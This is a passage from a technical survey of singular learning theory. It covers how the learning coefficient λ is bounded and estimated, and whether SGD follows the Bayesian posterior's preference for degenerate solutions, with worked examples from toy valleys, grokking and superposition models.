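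Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a general bound of this type for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation. The bound on 2λ is the rank of the Fisher matrix at the solution plus a count of independent ways the spare neurons can change the output. Each way has a power, which is the power to which the incoming weights enter. The powers of the ways counted can add up to at most the number of incoming weights of the spare neurons. A way can be counted in part, which adds the same fraction of its power. The count also cannot exceed the number of outgoing weights of the spare neurons. In the example, the rank is 2 and the spare neuron has one incoming weight. For the dead neuron the power is 1, so the count is 1 and 2λ is at most 3. For the twins the power is 2, so the count is one half and 2λ is at most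 2.5.

With one input, Kurumadani's formula matches the exact values already known. With more inputs it can overestimate λ, but it still shows how far λ can fall below half the number of weights. For a tanh network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output that learns a one-neuron target, half the number of weights is 550, while the formula gives an upper bound of 55.

Exact values of λ for deep networks are known mainly for linear activations, from a formula by Miki Aoyagi. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the formula gives λ = 3/2 if the target is zero and λ = 2 if it has one or two modes. The one-mode and two-mode cases differ only in multiplicity, so a target with fewer modes does not always have a lower λ.

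### How a Bayesian learner trades fit against λ

Bayesian learning does not produce a single weight setting. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution φ(w) over all weights, and multiplies it by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on n training samples. After rescaling, the result is the *posterior*. The posterior probability of a region U around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's *free energy*:

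F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, integrated over U

Most of the integral comes from weights whose excess loss is below about 1/n, because the exponential makes the rest negligible. By the volume law, these weights occupy a volume proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F ≈ nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

The omitted remainder stays bounded as n grows. A worse fit adds a penalty proportional to n, and a higher λ adds one proportional to log n. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior therefore shifts toward the one with the lower λ as n grows.

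Suppose a simple solution has a per-sample loss 0.001 higher than a complex one and a λ lower by 10. The simple solution's free energy minus the complex one's is then 0.001n − 10 log n. At n = 10,000 this is about 10 − 92 = −82, so the simple solution's posterior probability is higher by a factor of e⁸². The two terms balance at n ≈ 117,000. At n = 200,000 the difference is about +78, and nearly all the probability is on the complex solution. The switch is abrupt, but its position is approximate, since a difference of 10 in the omitted terms would move it by about 11,000 samples.

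The same coefficient also determines the Bayesian prediction's expected error on new data, measured as the divergence from the true distribution. If the network can represent the true function, this error is about λ/n, where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples from a one-neuron target, a one-neuron tanh network has an error of about 0.001. A two-neuron network has twice as many weights, but its error is about 0.00125, because the λ of the whole network is the lowest λ among its perfect fits, which is 5/4.

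The proof requires independent samples, a loss that is a negative log-likelihood (squared error and cross-entropy both qualify), and a prior that is positive at the solution. The model must also depend analytically on its weights, so the proof does not apply directly to ReLU networks. All the best weight settings must make the same predictions, and a related condition limits the variance of the loss. These last two conditions hold if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues find it unclear whether they are reasonable for real data. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The formula describes a fixed network as n grows.

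This argument doesn't involve a gradient, a learning rate or a starting point, and n is the number of samples, not training steps. Whether SGD also tends toward the same solutions is a separate question.

### A low λ is not the same as a simple function

Even for a Bayesian learner, a preference for low λ explains a preference for simple functions only if simple functions have low λ. Lau and colleagues show with an artificial model that they need not. The model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

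f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, the error is proportional to 1 − w, so the squared error gives λ = ½ for the identity. Near w = 0, the error is proportional to w⁸, so λ is only 1/16 for the lookup table. If the data fitted both equally well, the posterior would favour the random table.

In their response to Skalse, Lau and colleagues accept the main criticism, which is that λ measures how hard it is for a particular architecture to specify a function, so explaining networks' simplicity by their bias toward low λ would be circular. They suspect that real architectures are different because their weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. This is unproven, so the volume argument alone does not support the simplicity claim.

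### Estimating λ by sampling

For practical networks nobody can calculate λ exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it at a trained solution w\* as follows:

1. Compute the training loss Lₙ(w\*).
2. Start a random walk at w\*. At each step, move the weights slightly downhill using the gradient on a small batch, pull them back towards w\* with strength γ, and add random noise.
3. Discard the steps before the loss levels off, and average the loss over the rest.
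4. Subtract Lₙ(w\*) from the average and multiply by nβ, where β = 1/log n.

The walk, *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), visits weights with a probability roughly proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w\*‖²). It uses gradients only to sample, and each step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD.

An example with one weight shows why this works. If the excess loss is w² and γ is negligible, samples from the walk follow a bell curve centered on zero, and their average squared value is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, the correct λ. For w⁴, the same calculation gives ¼. In a large network with a million samples, nβ is about 72,400, so if the average loss rises by 0.01 during the walk, the estimate is about 724.

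Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true learning coefficient. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights, including those trained by SGD. This is a strong test of the sampler, but the minima were known and the data had no noise. They also tuned the sampler separately for each size of network.

### What goes wrong

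The estimate depends on the sampler's step size and on γ, the strength of the pull towards w\*. If the steps are too small, the walk doesn't reach its long-run distribution and the estimate is too low; if they are too large, the walk becomes unstable. If γ is too small, the walk can escape to a region of lower loss, which can even make the estimate negative. If γ is too large, the estimate mainly reflects the pull towards w\*. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude as γ and the step size changed.

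In the one-weight example, an excess loss of aw² gives an estimate of a/(2a + γ/(nβ)), which is close to ½ only if γ/(nβ) is much smaller than 2a. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used an nβ of about 22 and a γ of 100 for its language model, so γ/(nβ) was about 4.6. A direction with a = 2.3 then contributes ¼, and one with a = 0.01 contributes only 0.002, although the true contribution is ½ in both cases. The estimate therefore depends on curvature, while the theoretical λ does not. Comparisons between networks or checkpoints make sense only at identical settings, and even then a change in the estimate may reflect a change in curvature rather than in λ.

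If the multiplicity m is above 1, the estimate of the learning coefficient is too low by about (m−1)/log(nβ). For the loss w₁²w₂² with nβ = 10,000, the estimate is roughly 0.1 below the true value of 0.5.

Researchers often estimate λ throughout training, but λ is defined only at minima, and a network in mid-training usually hasn't reached one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that if the loss has slope g and no curvature, the estimate is −(nβ·g)²/γ. With nβ = 1,000, g = 0.1 and γ = 10,000, this is −1. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by making the pull towards w\* strong enough, but they describe the reason this works as an open problem.

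In 2019, Imai proposed an alternative that needs no baseline loss. It multiplies the variance of the loss during the walk by (nβ)². For w² this also gives ½. But if the loss comes from a small batch, its random error adds to the variance, and the multiplication makes this addition much larger. At nβ = 10,000, an error with a standard deviation of 0.0001 adds 1 to the estimate.

Cai's correction evaluates the same weights on several fresh batches, measures how much the results vary, and subtracts the corresponding variance. In five runs of a small network on MNIST, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Noise can also reverse the apparent trend: the uncorrected curve fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run, while the corrected curve reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. The correction does not fix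 errors in the walk, and the variance on a slope is still non-zero even without curvature.

### Reading single directions

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) avoids the random walk. The method finds a direction in weight space that the network has stopped using, moves the weights a distance t along it, and records how sensitive the predictions are to further movement. If the output changes in proportion to tᵏ, this sensitivity, the Fisher information along the direction, grows as t^(2(k−1)), so the slope on a log-log plot gives k. The direction's own learning coefficient is 1/(2k).

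A neuron with all its weights at zero is a simple case. With GELU, increasing its incoming and outgoing weights together in proportion to t changes the output in proportion to t², so k = 2. In a trained Transformer block, Shirodkar measured k = 1.95 along the dead direction but only 1.26 along the axis of a single weight, because the dead direction was a mixture of many weights. Some directions, such as rescaling a neuron, leave the function exactly unchanged. The method measures no growth along these, so it can distinguish them from true singularities.

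The values for single directions don't determine λ, which also depends on how the singular directions meet. For the dead tanh neuron, the direction that raises u₂ and v₂ together has a coefficient of ¼, but the pair of weights contributes ½ to λ. The method also works only if a dead direction has formed, and Shirodkar found that standard optimisers can leave a deep network's dead structure too diffuse to have a measurable k.

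### Curves during training

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all lowered the sampling estimate of the learning coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero. They did not vary degeneracy on its own, so the settings may have improved accuracy in some way other than by increasing degeneracy.

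Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate during the training of two small Transformers. The first had two attention layers and about 3 million weights, and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. They smoothed the curve of estimates, plotted it against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve was level. They examined what the model had learned in each stage only after that.

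| Steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, using token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Heads of the last kind are *induction heads*, which let the model complete an unfamiliar name, for example, after seeing it once. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds, though their exact boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and how often one saves the model.

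The second Transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples in its input. For the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best guess without them. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000, the estimated learning coefficient fell sharply while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Measures of curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in this model.

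The stretches where λ falls are the most interesting result because two familiar accounts of stagewise learning do not predict them. In saddle-to-saddle training, the effective width rises from stage to stage. In the two-basin example, more data moves the posterior to a higher λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues do not fully explain the fall. They conjecture that the weights that went to zero explain part of it, and these weights suggest a link with singular configurations.

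These results do not show that degeneracy causes the stages. When a new circuit forms, the loss around the weights changes shape, so the estimated learning coefficient would change even if degeneracy had no influence on training. Hoogland and colleagues leave causation to future work, and the 2025 journal version replaces "drives" in the title with "and".

A later paper, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, applies the idea to parts of the same language model. They vary only one attention head's weights during the walk and hold all other weights fixed. They can also measure the loss on a different kind of text from the training data. The heads' curves start out similar and then diverge, with distinctive patterns for different types of head. Measuring heads separately locates the change more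 precisely, but the evidence is still correlational. Their leading hypothesis is that structure in the data makes the heads specialise, in which case the coefficient reflects that specialisation.

### Grokking in quadratic networks

*Grokking* is a long delay between fitting the training data and predicting new examples correctly. Cullen and colleagues propose that the network first reaches a memorising solution with a high λ, and later moves to a generalising one with a lower λ. They tested this on networks with z² hidden units, trained on addition modulo a prime p.

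In the main experiment, with p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds, training accuracy rose almost immediately while accuracy on new examples stayed low. The estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalise, even though the estimate used only the training data. The total curvature of the loss rose and fell with the estimate until the end of the transition, then rose again while the estimate continued to fall.

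The formulas in the same paper do not show that generalising solutions have a lower λ than memorising ones, as proposed. For a network with K hidden units, a memorising solution whose incoming weights stay frozen has a λ between p(2p−1)/2 and pK/2, while a typical solution in which all the weights can vary has λ = K(3p−1)/2. In the main experiment, λ is about 2,800 to 27,100 for memorising solutions and 80,896 for the generalising solution, which is the opposite order. The comparison is also uneven, because freezing the incoming weights removes two thirds of the weights from the count.

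Cullen and colleagues treat their generalising value only as a reference, because a solution with fewer distinct neurons would have a lower λ. By their formula, λ would fall below the upper memorising value only if the solution had at most 343 distinct neurons out of 1,024. But their final estimates of λ grew in proportion to the network's width, which they take as evidence that a wide network does not just learn a small solution and leave the other neurons spare. If so, the network would not grok by moving into a small subnetwork of fixed size.

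The experiment therefore shows that the estimate falls as the network generalises, but not that a lower λ causes training to reach the generalising solution. Training included weight decay, which could simplify the solution by itself, and Cullen and colleagues state that their theory describes which solution the posterior favours, not how SGD moves.

### Changing λ on purpose

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, come closest to a causal test, because they choose training data to change λ. They trained Transformers to judge whether bracket sequences were correctly nested. On the training data, a network could also get every answer right by checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets matched. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change each solution's λ. They then retrained networks on data reweighted to raise one solution's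 λ relative to the other's, and the share of networks that learned each solution shifted.

This is better evidence than a curve that changes at the same time as behaviour, because the intervention was chosen in advance using the theory. However, it does not isolate the effect of degeneracy. The sequences with the largest effects were nearly nested or had nearly equal numbers of brackets, and changing their weight also changes the gradients from the first training step. Testing the effect of λ alone would require changing λ without changing those early gradients.

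## Whether SGD ends where the Bayesian argument says

Training would share the Bayesian preference for a low λ if SGD visited each region of weight space about as often as the posterior weights it. One process that does so is *Langevin dynamics*, which is gradient flow plus random noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dB

The temperature T sets the strength of the noise. After a long time, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). If L is the average loss on n samples and T = 1/n, this distribution is the posterior with a flat prior.

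*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) points out that SGD would follow this equation if the covariance of its gradient noise were constant and proportional to the identity matrix. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows how SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate Bayesian inference around an optimum, but the analysis requires a minimum that is quadratic in every direction. Cullen and colleagues rely on a similar correspondence in their work on grokking, and assume that the noise is non-degenerate and varies slowly with the weights. These assumptions are doubtful near a singular configuration, because directions that the Jacobian sends to zero get no gradient and therefore no noise.

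### Two valleys

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested the correspondence on models small enough to plot. A model with two weights computes f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial. The inputs and targets are independent random numbers, so the best function is zero and the excess loss is proportional to Q². They compared two losses:

- the *quadratic valley*, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁²
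- the *quartic valley*, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴

In both, the loss is at its minimum along the whole line w₁ = 0, and the origin is the most degenerate point on it. The names refer to how the loss rises on either side of the line.

They ran SGD 1,000 times in each valley for 5,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20 examples. In the quadratic valley the runs moved along the line towards the origin, slowing as they approached, and did not reach it within the 5,000 steps. In the quartic valley the runs reached the line and stayed where they were, spread out along it, although no barrier separated them from the origin.

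The gradient on a single batch explains the difference. It equals

∇Q(w) · (Q(w)s − g)

where s is the batch average of x² and g is the batch average of x times the target. On the line Q is zero, which leaves −g∇Q. The average g is random and rarely zero. In the quadratic valley ∇Q on the line is (w₂², 0), so each batch pushes the weights sideways. In the quartic valley ∇Q is zero on the line, so every batch gradient vanishes and the weights cannot move.

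The rank of the Jacobian also distinguishes the two valleys. It is typically 1 in these models. In the quadratic valley it is 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it drops to 0, while in the quartic valley it is 0 along the entire line. SGD therefore drifted towards a singular configuration in the quadratic valley and got stuck at less degenerate singular configurations in the quartic valley.

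The drift in the quadratic valley is very slow. Sideways pushes keep w₁ fluctuating around zero with a variance of about η/(2B), where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. Off the line, the loss slopes slightly down towards the origin, and averaging this slope over the fluctuations gives a change in w₂ of about −η²w₂³/B per step. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, plain SGD needs about 300,000 steps to go from w₂ = 1 to w₂ = 0.5, and a hundred times as many to go from 0.1 to 0.05. Momentum, which Corlouer and Macé used when they plotted distances from the origin, speeds up the drift. Gradient flow has no such fluctuations and would stop as soon as it reached the line.

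Gradient noise moves the weights along the line towards lower curvature. The curvature across the valley is proportional to w₂⁴, so it changes along the line. λ has the same value everywhere on the line except at the origin, so it can't determine which way a run drifts. Li, Wang and Arora had already shown in 2022 that gradient noise can produce such a drift along a smooth set of minima. Here the flattest point also has the lowest λ, so the experiment can't distinguish a tendency towards low curvature from a tendency towards low λ.

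The drift also depends on errors in the targets. If all the targets were exactly zero, g would be zero for every batch, and SGD would stop on the line in both valleys.

Close to the quartic line, a batch multiplies w₁ by roughly 1 + 2ηw₂²g, so stochastic collapse also tends to hold the weights there.

Corlouer and Macé proved a more general version of this for models that are linear in their inputs and analytic in their weights. Near a critical point, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so it vanishes in degenerate directions. SGD is seldom as stuck in a real network as it is in the quartic valley. For example, the two-neuron tanh network with twin neurons has a Jacobian of rank 2, so batches still push its four weights in two directions.

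### How strong the Bayesian pull is

The Bayesian prediction is weak for the quartic valley, so its failure there is less clear than it looks. In polar coordinates, the quadratic valley's loss is r⁶cos²θ and the area element contributes a factor of r. The radius gives (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and the angle gives 1/2, so λ at the origin is the smaller of the two, 1/3. For the quartic valley, the loss is r⁸cos⁴θ, and the radius and the angle both give 1/4.

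| Valley | λ on the line | λ at the origin | Multiplicity at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Quartic | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

In the quartic valley, then, the origin differs from the rest of the line (where m = 1) only in its multiplicity m, so the posterior favours the origin only by a factor that grows like log n. Corlouer and Macé use a formula for λ that gives twice the standard values, and they describe the origin as having a different λ from the rest of the line in this valley too, although the two are equal under the standard definition.

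The difference between a power of n and a logarithm is large in practice. With a uniform prior on w₂ from −1 to 1, half the posterior lies within 0.1 of the origin after about a million samples in the quadratic valley, but only after around 10¹³ in the quartic valley. SGD did not follow the Bayesian preference for the origin, but that preference was weak. With the 5,000 samples that Corlouer and Macé used for their plot of the posterior, only about 15% of it lies within 0.1 of the origin, compared with 10% if it were spread evenly along the line.

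### Barriers between minima

When two minima are separate, the weights also have to climb a barrier to get from one to the other. For the one-weight loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, λ is 1/2 at −w₀ and 1/4 at w₀. Corlouer and Macé ran SGD 10,000 times with w₀ = 1.8, for 500 steps each, and almost all the runs that began near −w₀ soon crossed to w₀, the more degenerate minimum.

This agrees with the Bayesian prediction, but sharpness is enough to explain it. For half the squared error, the curvature at −w₀ is (2w₀)⁴, or about 168 when w₀ is 1.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent becomes unstable at a curvature of 200, and this close to that limit, modest noise can throw the weights out of the minimum. In the tests, runs escaped only at learning rates above about 0.007 and with w₀ above about 1.6. Increasing w₀ raises the barrier as well as sharpening the minimum, yet the runs escaped more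 easily.

They then made both minima degenerate, with the loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, so that λ is 1/6 at w₀ and 1/4 at −w₀. No run crossed from −w₀ to w₀, with or without momentum. More runs ended at w₀ only because more started on its side. The top of the barrier is at −w₀/5, so if the starting points are spread evenly between the minima, gradient flow takes 60% of them to w₀. More data would raise the posterior odds in favour of w₀, though only in proportion to n^(1/12), so a million times as much data would roughly triple them, but it would not change the 60% share.

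Would Langevin dynamics have crossed? Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, worked out how long it takes to leave a degenerate minimum at low temperature. They assume weights on a periodic domain and a single ordinary saddle between two sets of perfect fits. If there are d weights and the barrier has height h, the average time is proportional to

e^(h/T) · T^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/T)^(m−1)

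A lower λ means a longer stay in a minimum, in line with the posterior, but the barrier height matters far more. For w₀ = 1 the barrier is about 1.22, which at T = 0.05 multiplies the escape time by an exponential factor of about 4 × 10¹⁰. Lowering λ from 1/4 to 1/6 multiplies it by only 1.28, apart from a constant that depends on the shape of the minimum. Langevin dynamics would probably not have crossed during the experiment either, so the failure to cross is weak evidence about SGD's noise in particular. It shows that a correct theory of the long-run distribution can fail to predict where training is after a realistic number of steps.

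### The same valleys with equal noise in every direction

The quartic valley has no barrier, so it is better for testing whether the noise or the loss is responsible. The comparison is possible because Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied how Langevin dynamics moves along a connected set of perfect fits as the temperature goes to zero, on a time scale long enough for this movement to remain visible.

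The analysis groups perfect fits with the same λ and m into *strata*. A stratum is more singular than another if its λ is lower, or if its λ is the same and its m is higher. Larsson proved that, after rescaling, the diffusion's Dirichlet form (a mathematical object that characterises it) converges on each stratum to the Dirichlet form of a random motion within that stratum. That motion continues until it leaves the region under study or reaches a more singular stratum, where a new motion can begin. This suggests that the weights pass through increasingly singular strata and end in the most singular one they can reach without leaving the set of perfect fits.

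Larsson's main example is the loss x₁^(2k₁)·x₂^(2k₂), which is zero on both coordinate axes. Suppose the weights start on the x₁-axis, away from the origin.

1. The loss confines x₂ to values near zero, where it fluctuates quickly while x₁ moves slowly.
2. These fluctuations keep the average loss at T/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁.
3. The slope of the loss in x₁ is 2k₁/x₁ times the loss. On the longer time scale, the average push on x₁ is therefore −(k₁/k₂)/x₁.

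The push always points towards the origin, where the two axes cross, and grows without limit close to it. The valley widens in that direction, which gives sideways noise more room. What the weights do after reaching the origin depends on the exponents. For x₁⁴x₂², λ is 1/2 on the x₁-axis and 1/4 on the x₂-axis, and the weights switch to the x₂-axis and keep moving along it forever, sometimes passing back through the origin. For x₁²x₂², λ is 1/2 on both axes and only the multiplicity is higher where they cross, and the weights stop at the origin.

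The same calculation applies to Corlouer and Macé's valleys. The width of the quadratic valley is proportional to 1/w₂², which gives a push of −2/w₂, and that of the quartic valley is proportional to 1/|w₂|, which gives −1/w₂. Both pushes are strong enough to bring the weights to the origin and keep them there. From a distance of 1, half the runs would arrive by time 0.21 in the quadratic valley and by time 0.36 in the quartic one. In Larsson's normalisation, one unit of time is 1/η² steps, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

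Langevin dynamics is thus only moderately slower in the quartic valley, whereas SGD doesn't move along it at all. Since the loss is the same for both, the difference must come from the shape of SGD's noise, which disappears where the Bayesian argument depends on noise to keep the weights moving.

This comparison assumes that the process converges to Larsson's candidate limit. Larsson has not proved this, or that the motions on successive strata join into a single process. The method does not extend directly to noise that varies with the weights, as SGD's does, and a noise covariance equal to the matrix of second derivatives is one of the cases left open. The loss must also be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks. The theorem describes a small learning rate on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's theory describes the population loss as the number of samples grows.

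SGD's own noise can nevertheless favour degenerate solutions in some networks. In *SGD vs GD*, Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024) show that in continuous-time training of a two-layer linear network, gradient descent preserves the rank of the starting weights, whereas SGD with label noise lowers it from any starting point. So the quartic valley does not show that gradient noise always keeps SGD from reaching more singular weights. The effect depends on how the noise changes near the particular singular set.

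### Pentagons and hexagons

The valleys are polynomials chosen by hand. For a small neural network, the closest comparison between the posterior and SGD comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network has to compress six input features into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

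Each input has only one non-zero feature. Each feature has its own column of W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At the critical points that matter in this model, the arrows for the represented features end at the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six features, and a hexagon represents all six.

| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
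| Pentagon with a constant positive guess for the dropped feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon has to fix three numbers that the plain pentagon leaves free, namely the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. Each adds 1/2 to λ. With few samples the posterior should therefore favour the pentagon, and with many samples the hexagon. Using unrounded losses, the two free energies are equal when

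0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n ≈ 601. When Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled the posterior, the change came between 600 and 700 samples. This is a good result for a formula that holds only as n goes to infinity, though it depends partly on the constant 2.75, which comes from the prior's penalty on larger weights. Without it, the prediction would be about 445. The formula for the remaining constants is unknown, and the paper assumes that the prior supplies the main part.

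They then trained the same network by SGD on 1,000 samples. One set of runs started near a four-sided arrangement, and another set of 400 started from samples of the posterior for n = 100. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known critical points. When a run moved from one plateau to another, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. Most of the 30 seeds in the first set showed no such transition.

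They never observed SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though their free-energy formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the plain pentagon at n = 1,000. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at each step, for example because of a high barrier. In this network, the posterior and SGD therefore have the same critical points but do not always make the same transitions between them.

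Chen, Lau and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*: if SGD moves from one critical point to another during training, the posterior also switches between the same two points at some number of samples. Free-energy calculations supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed. Those two were inconclusive because the switch would occur at so few samples.

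The hypothesis is easy to satisfy, however. Ignoring the constants, the posterior has a matching switch whenever a transition lowers the loss and raises λ. Saddle-to-saddle training lowers the loss while adding effective units, so its transitions would usually satisfy the hypothesis even if the posterior had no influence on training. A transition that lowered both the loss and λ would be a more demanding test. The long decline in estimated λ that Hoogland and colleagues later found in a Transformer may be an example, but only if the network moved between critical points and the estimate tracked the true λ.

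Later work has not settled the matter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites these experiments as verification for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the link to stages in SGD conjectural. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact only for Bayesian learning. It argues, however, that SGD is closer to Bayesian learning than it appears, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian rule. That derivation makes the resemblance less surprising, but does not show how good the approximation is at a degenerate minimum.

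### Agreement over functions

The evidence for agreement is stronger if one compares functions instead of weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained standard networks to zero training error and estimated how often SGD arrived at each function. They compared this frequency with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, given zero error on the same training set.

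The two probabilities correlated strongly. A tiny fraction of the possible functions held most of the posterior probability, and SGD mostly found these functions. Among them, SGD tended to find those with higher posterior probability more often. The paper concludes that SGD behaves to first order like a Bayesian sampler, and that the optimiser is not the main source of the preference for simple functions. Differences between optimisers have smaller, second-order effects.

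This is compatible with the sticky valley, where every point on the line w₁ = 0 computes the same function, f(x) = 0. SGD and the posterior can therefore concentrate on completely different parts of the line, and a comparison of functions would still show perfect agreement. The results of Mingard and colleagues support a volume-based explanation of the bias toward simple functions, but they provide no evidence for the compression claim, which depends on the final weights.

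The results also do not show that λ is the right measure of volume. A classifier usually gives the same labels after a small change to its weights, so each labelling occupies a region of positive volume, and its posterior probability is that region's share of the prior. A function can occupy a large region for reasons that λ does not capture, such as low curvature or many equivalent weight settings.

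Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to explain the agreement by bringing λ into a model of SGD's motion. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are easier to reach than others. In a region where λ is roughly constant, their model gives a long-run distribution proportional to

exp(−γL(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

Here γ scales the gradient, ξ is the length scale at which one measures the motion, and dₛ, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the region. The effective temperature D/γ therefore depends on λ. If this is right, SGD samples a distorted version of the posterior, and someone who knows D can undo the distortion.

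They tested this on a small classification task with two crescent-shaped groups of points. They trained many identical networks by SGD, sampled the posterior approximately by SGLD, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD's solutions tended to have low estimated λ and fell into one cluster more often than the posterior samples did. After the correction, the two distributions over clusters almost coincided. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.009.

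The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because the theory does not determine ξ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose it by checking which values brought the predicted distribution of SGD solutions close to the observed one. The theory also assumes that SGD settles into a steady state, which they acknowledge may not exist when label noise keeps the weights circulating. And it replaces the noise in all directions with a single number, D. In the quartic valley, D would have to be zero on the line, where the formula breaks down. A stronger test would choose ξ using one dataset and use it to predict the clusters on another.

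## Whether the geometry of the function set favours smaller networks

Another argument for the simplicity claim relies on the geometry of the function set rather than on volume or noise. In this argument, the function set is a curved shape inside a larger space of functions, and training is a search for the point on that shape closest to a target. If the functions of smaller networks lay at sharp tips of the shape, they would be the closest points for many targets, and any method that finds a good fit would often end at one of them.

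### Subnetworks as singular points of the function set

A linear network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and three outputs can compute every 3×3 matrix of rank two or less. These matrices form an eight-dimensional set in a nine-dimensional space. The set is smooth at every matrix of rank two and singular at every matrix of lower rank, so its singular points are exactly the functions that a network with one hidden neuron can compute.

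Shahverdi and colleagues proved that subnetworks often give singular points in deep *fully connected* networks too, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Their theorem requires the activation φ to be a polynomial with more non-zero terms than the function set has dimensions, and the layer widths to meet a condition that resembles the bottleneck in the linear example. The idea is simplest in a network with one hidden layer, where one neuron has zero outgoing weights. That neuron's incoming weights w can take any values without changing the function, and for each choice of w, changing an outgoing weight moves the function in the direction φ(w·x). Together these choices give more independent directions than the function set has dimensions, which can happen only at a singular point.

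The converse is false. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026) shows this with a small example. The network has two inputs x and y, two hidden layers of two neurons with activation z², and two outputs. The function it computes has outputs u² and v², where u = x² + y² and v = x² − y². The network can square x and y in the first layer, combine the squares into u and v, and square those in the second layer. But u² − v² = (2xy)², so it can also square x + y and x − y in the first layer, combine the squares into u and 2xy, square those in the second layer, and obtain v² by subtraction.

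Swapping or rescaling neurons can't turn one of these weight settings into the other. The function set has eight dimensions and the Jacobian has rank 8 at both settings, but the two settings together give at least nine independent directions. Two sheets of the function set therefore cross at this function, even though every neuron is active and none is redundant. Graziani calls such points *exceptional singularities* and confirmed by exact computation that they occur in nineteen architectures. The construction depends on squares, and Graziani conjectures that exceptional singularities disappear once the activation degrees are high enough, provided any linear layers are merged first.

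### Where the Jacobian loses rank

Since the function set can be singular where the Jacobian has its typical rank, the Jacobian needs its own theorem. Kohn and colleagues proved one for fully connected networks with activation zʳ. Let L be the number of weight layers and D the largest width of any layer except the input. If

r > 9(D(D−1))^(L−1)

then the rank falls below its typical value at subnetworks and nowhere else.

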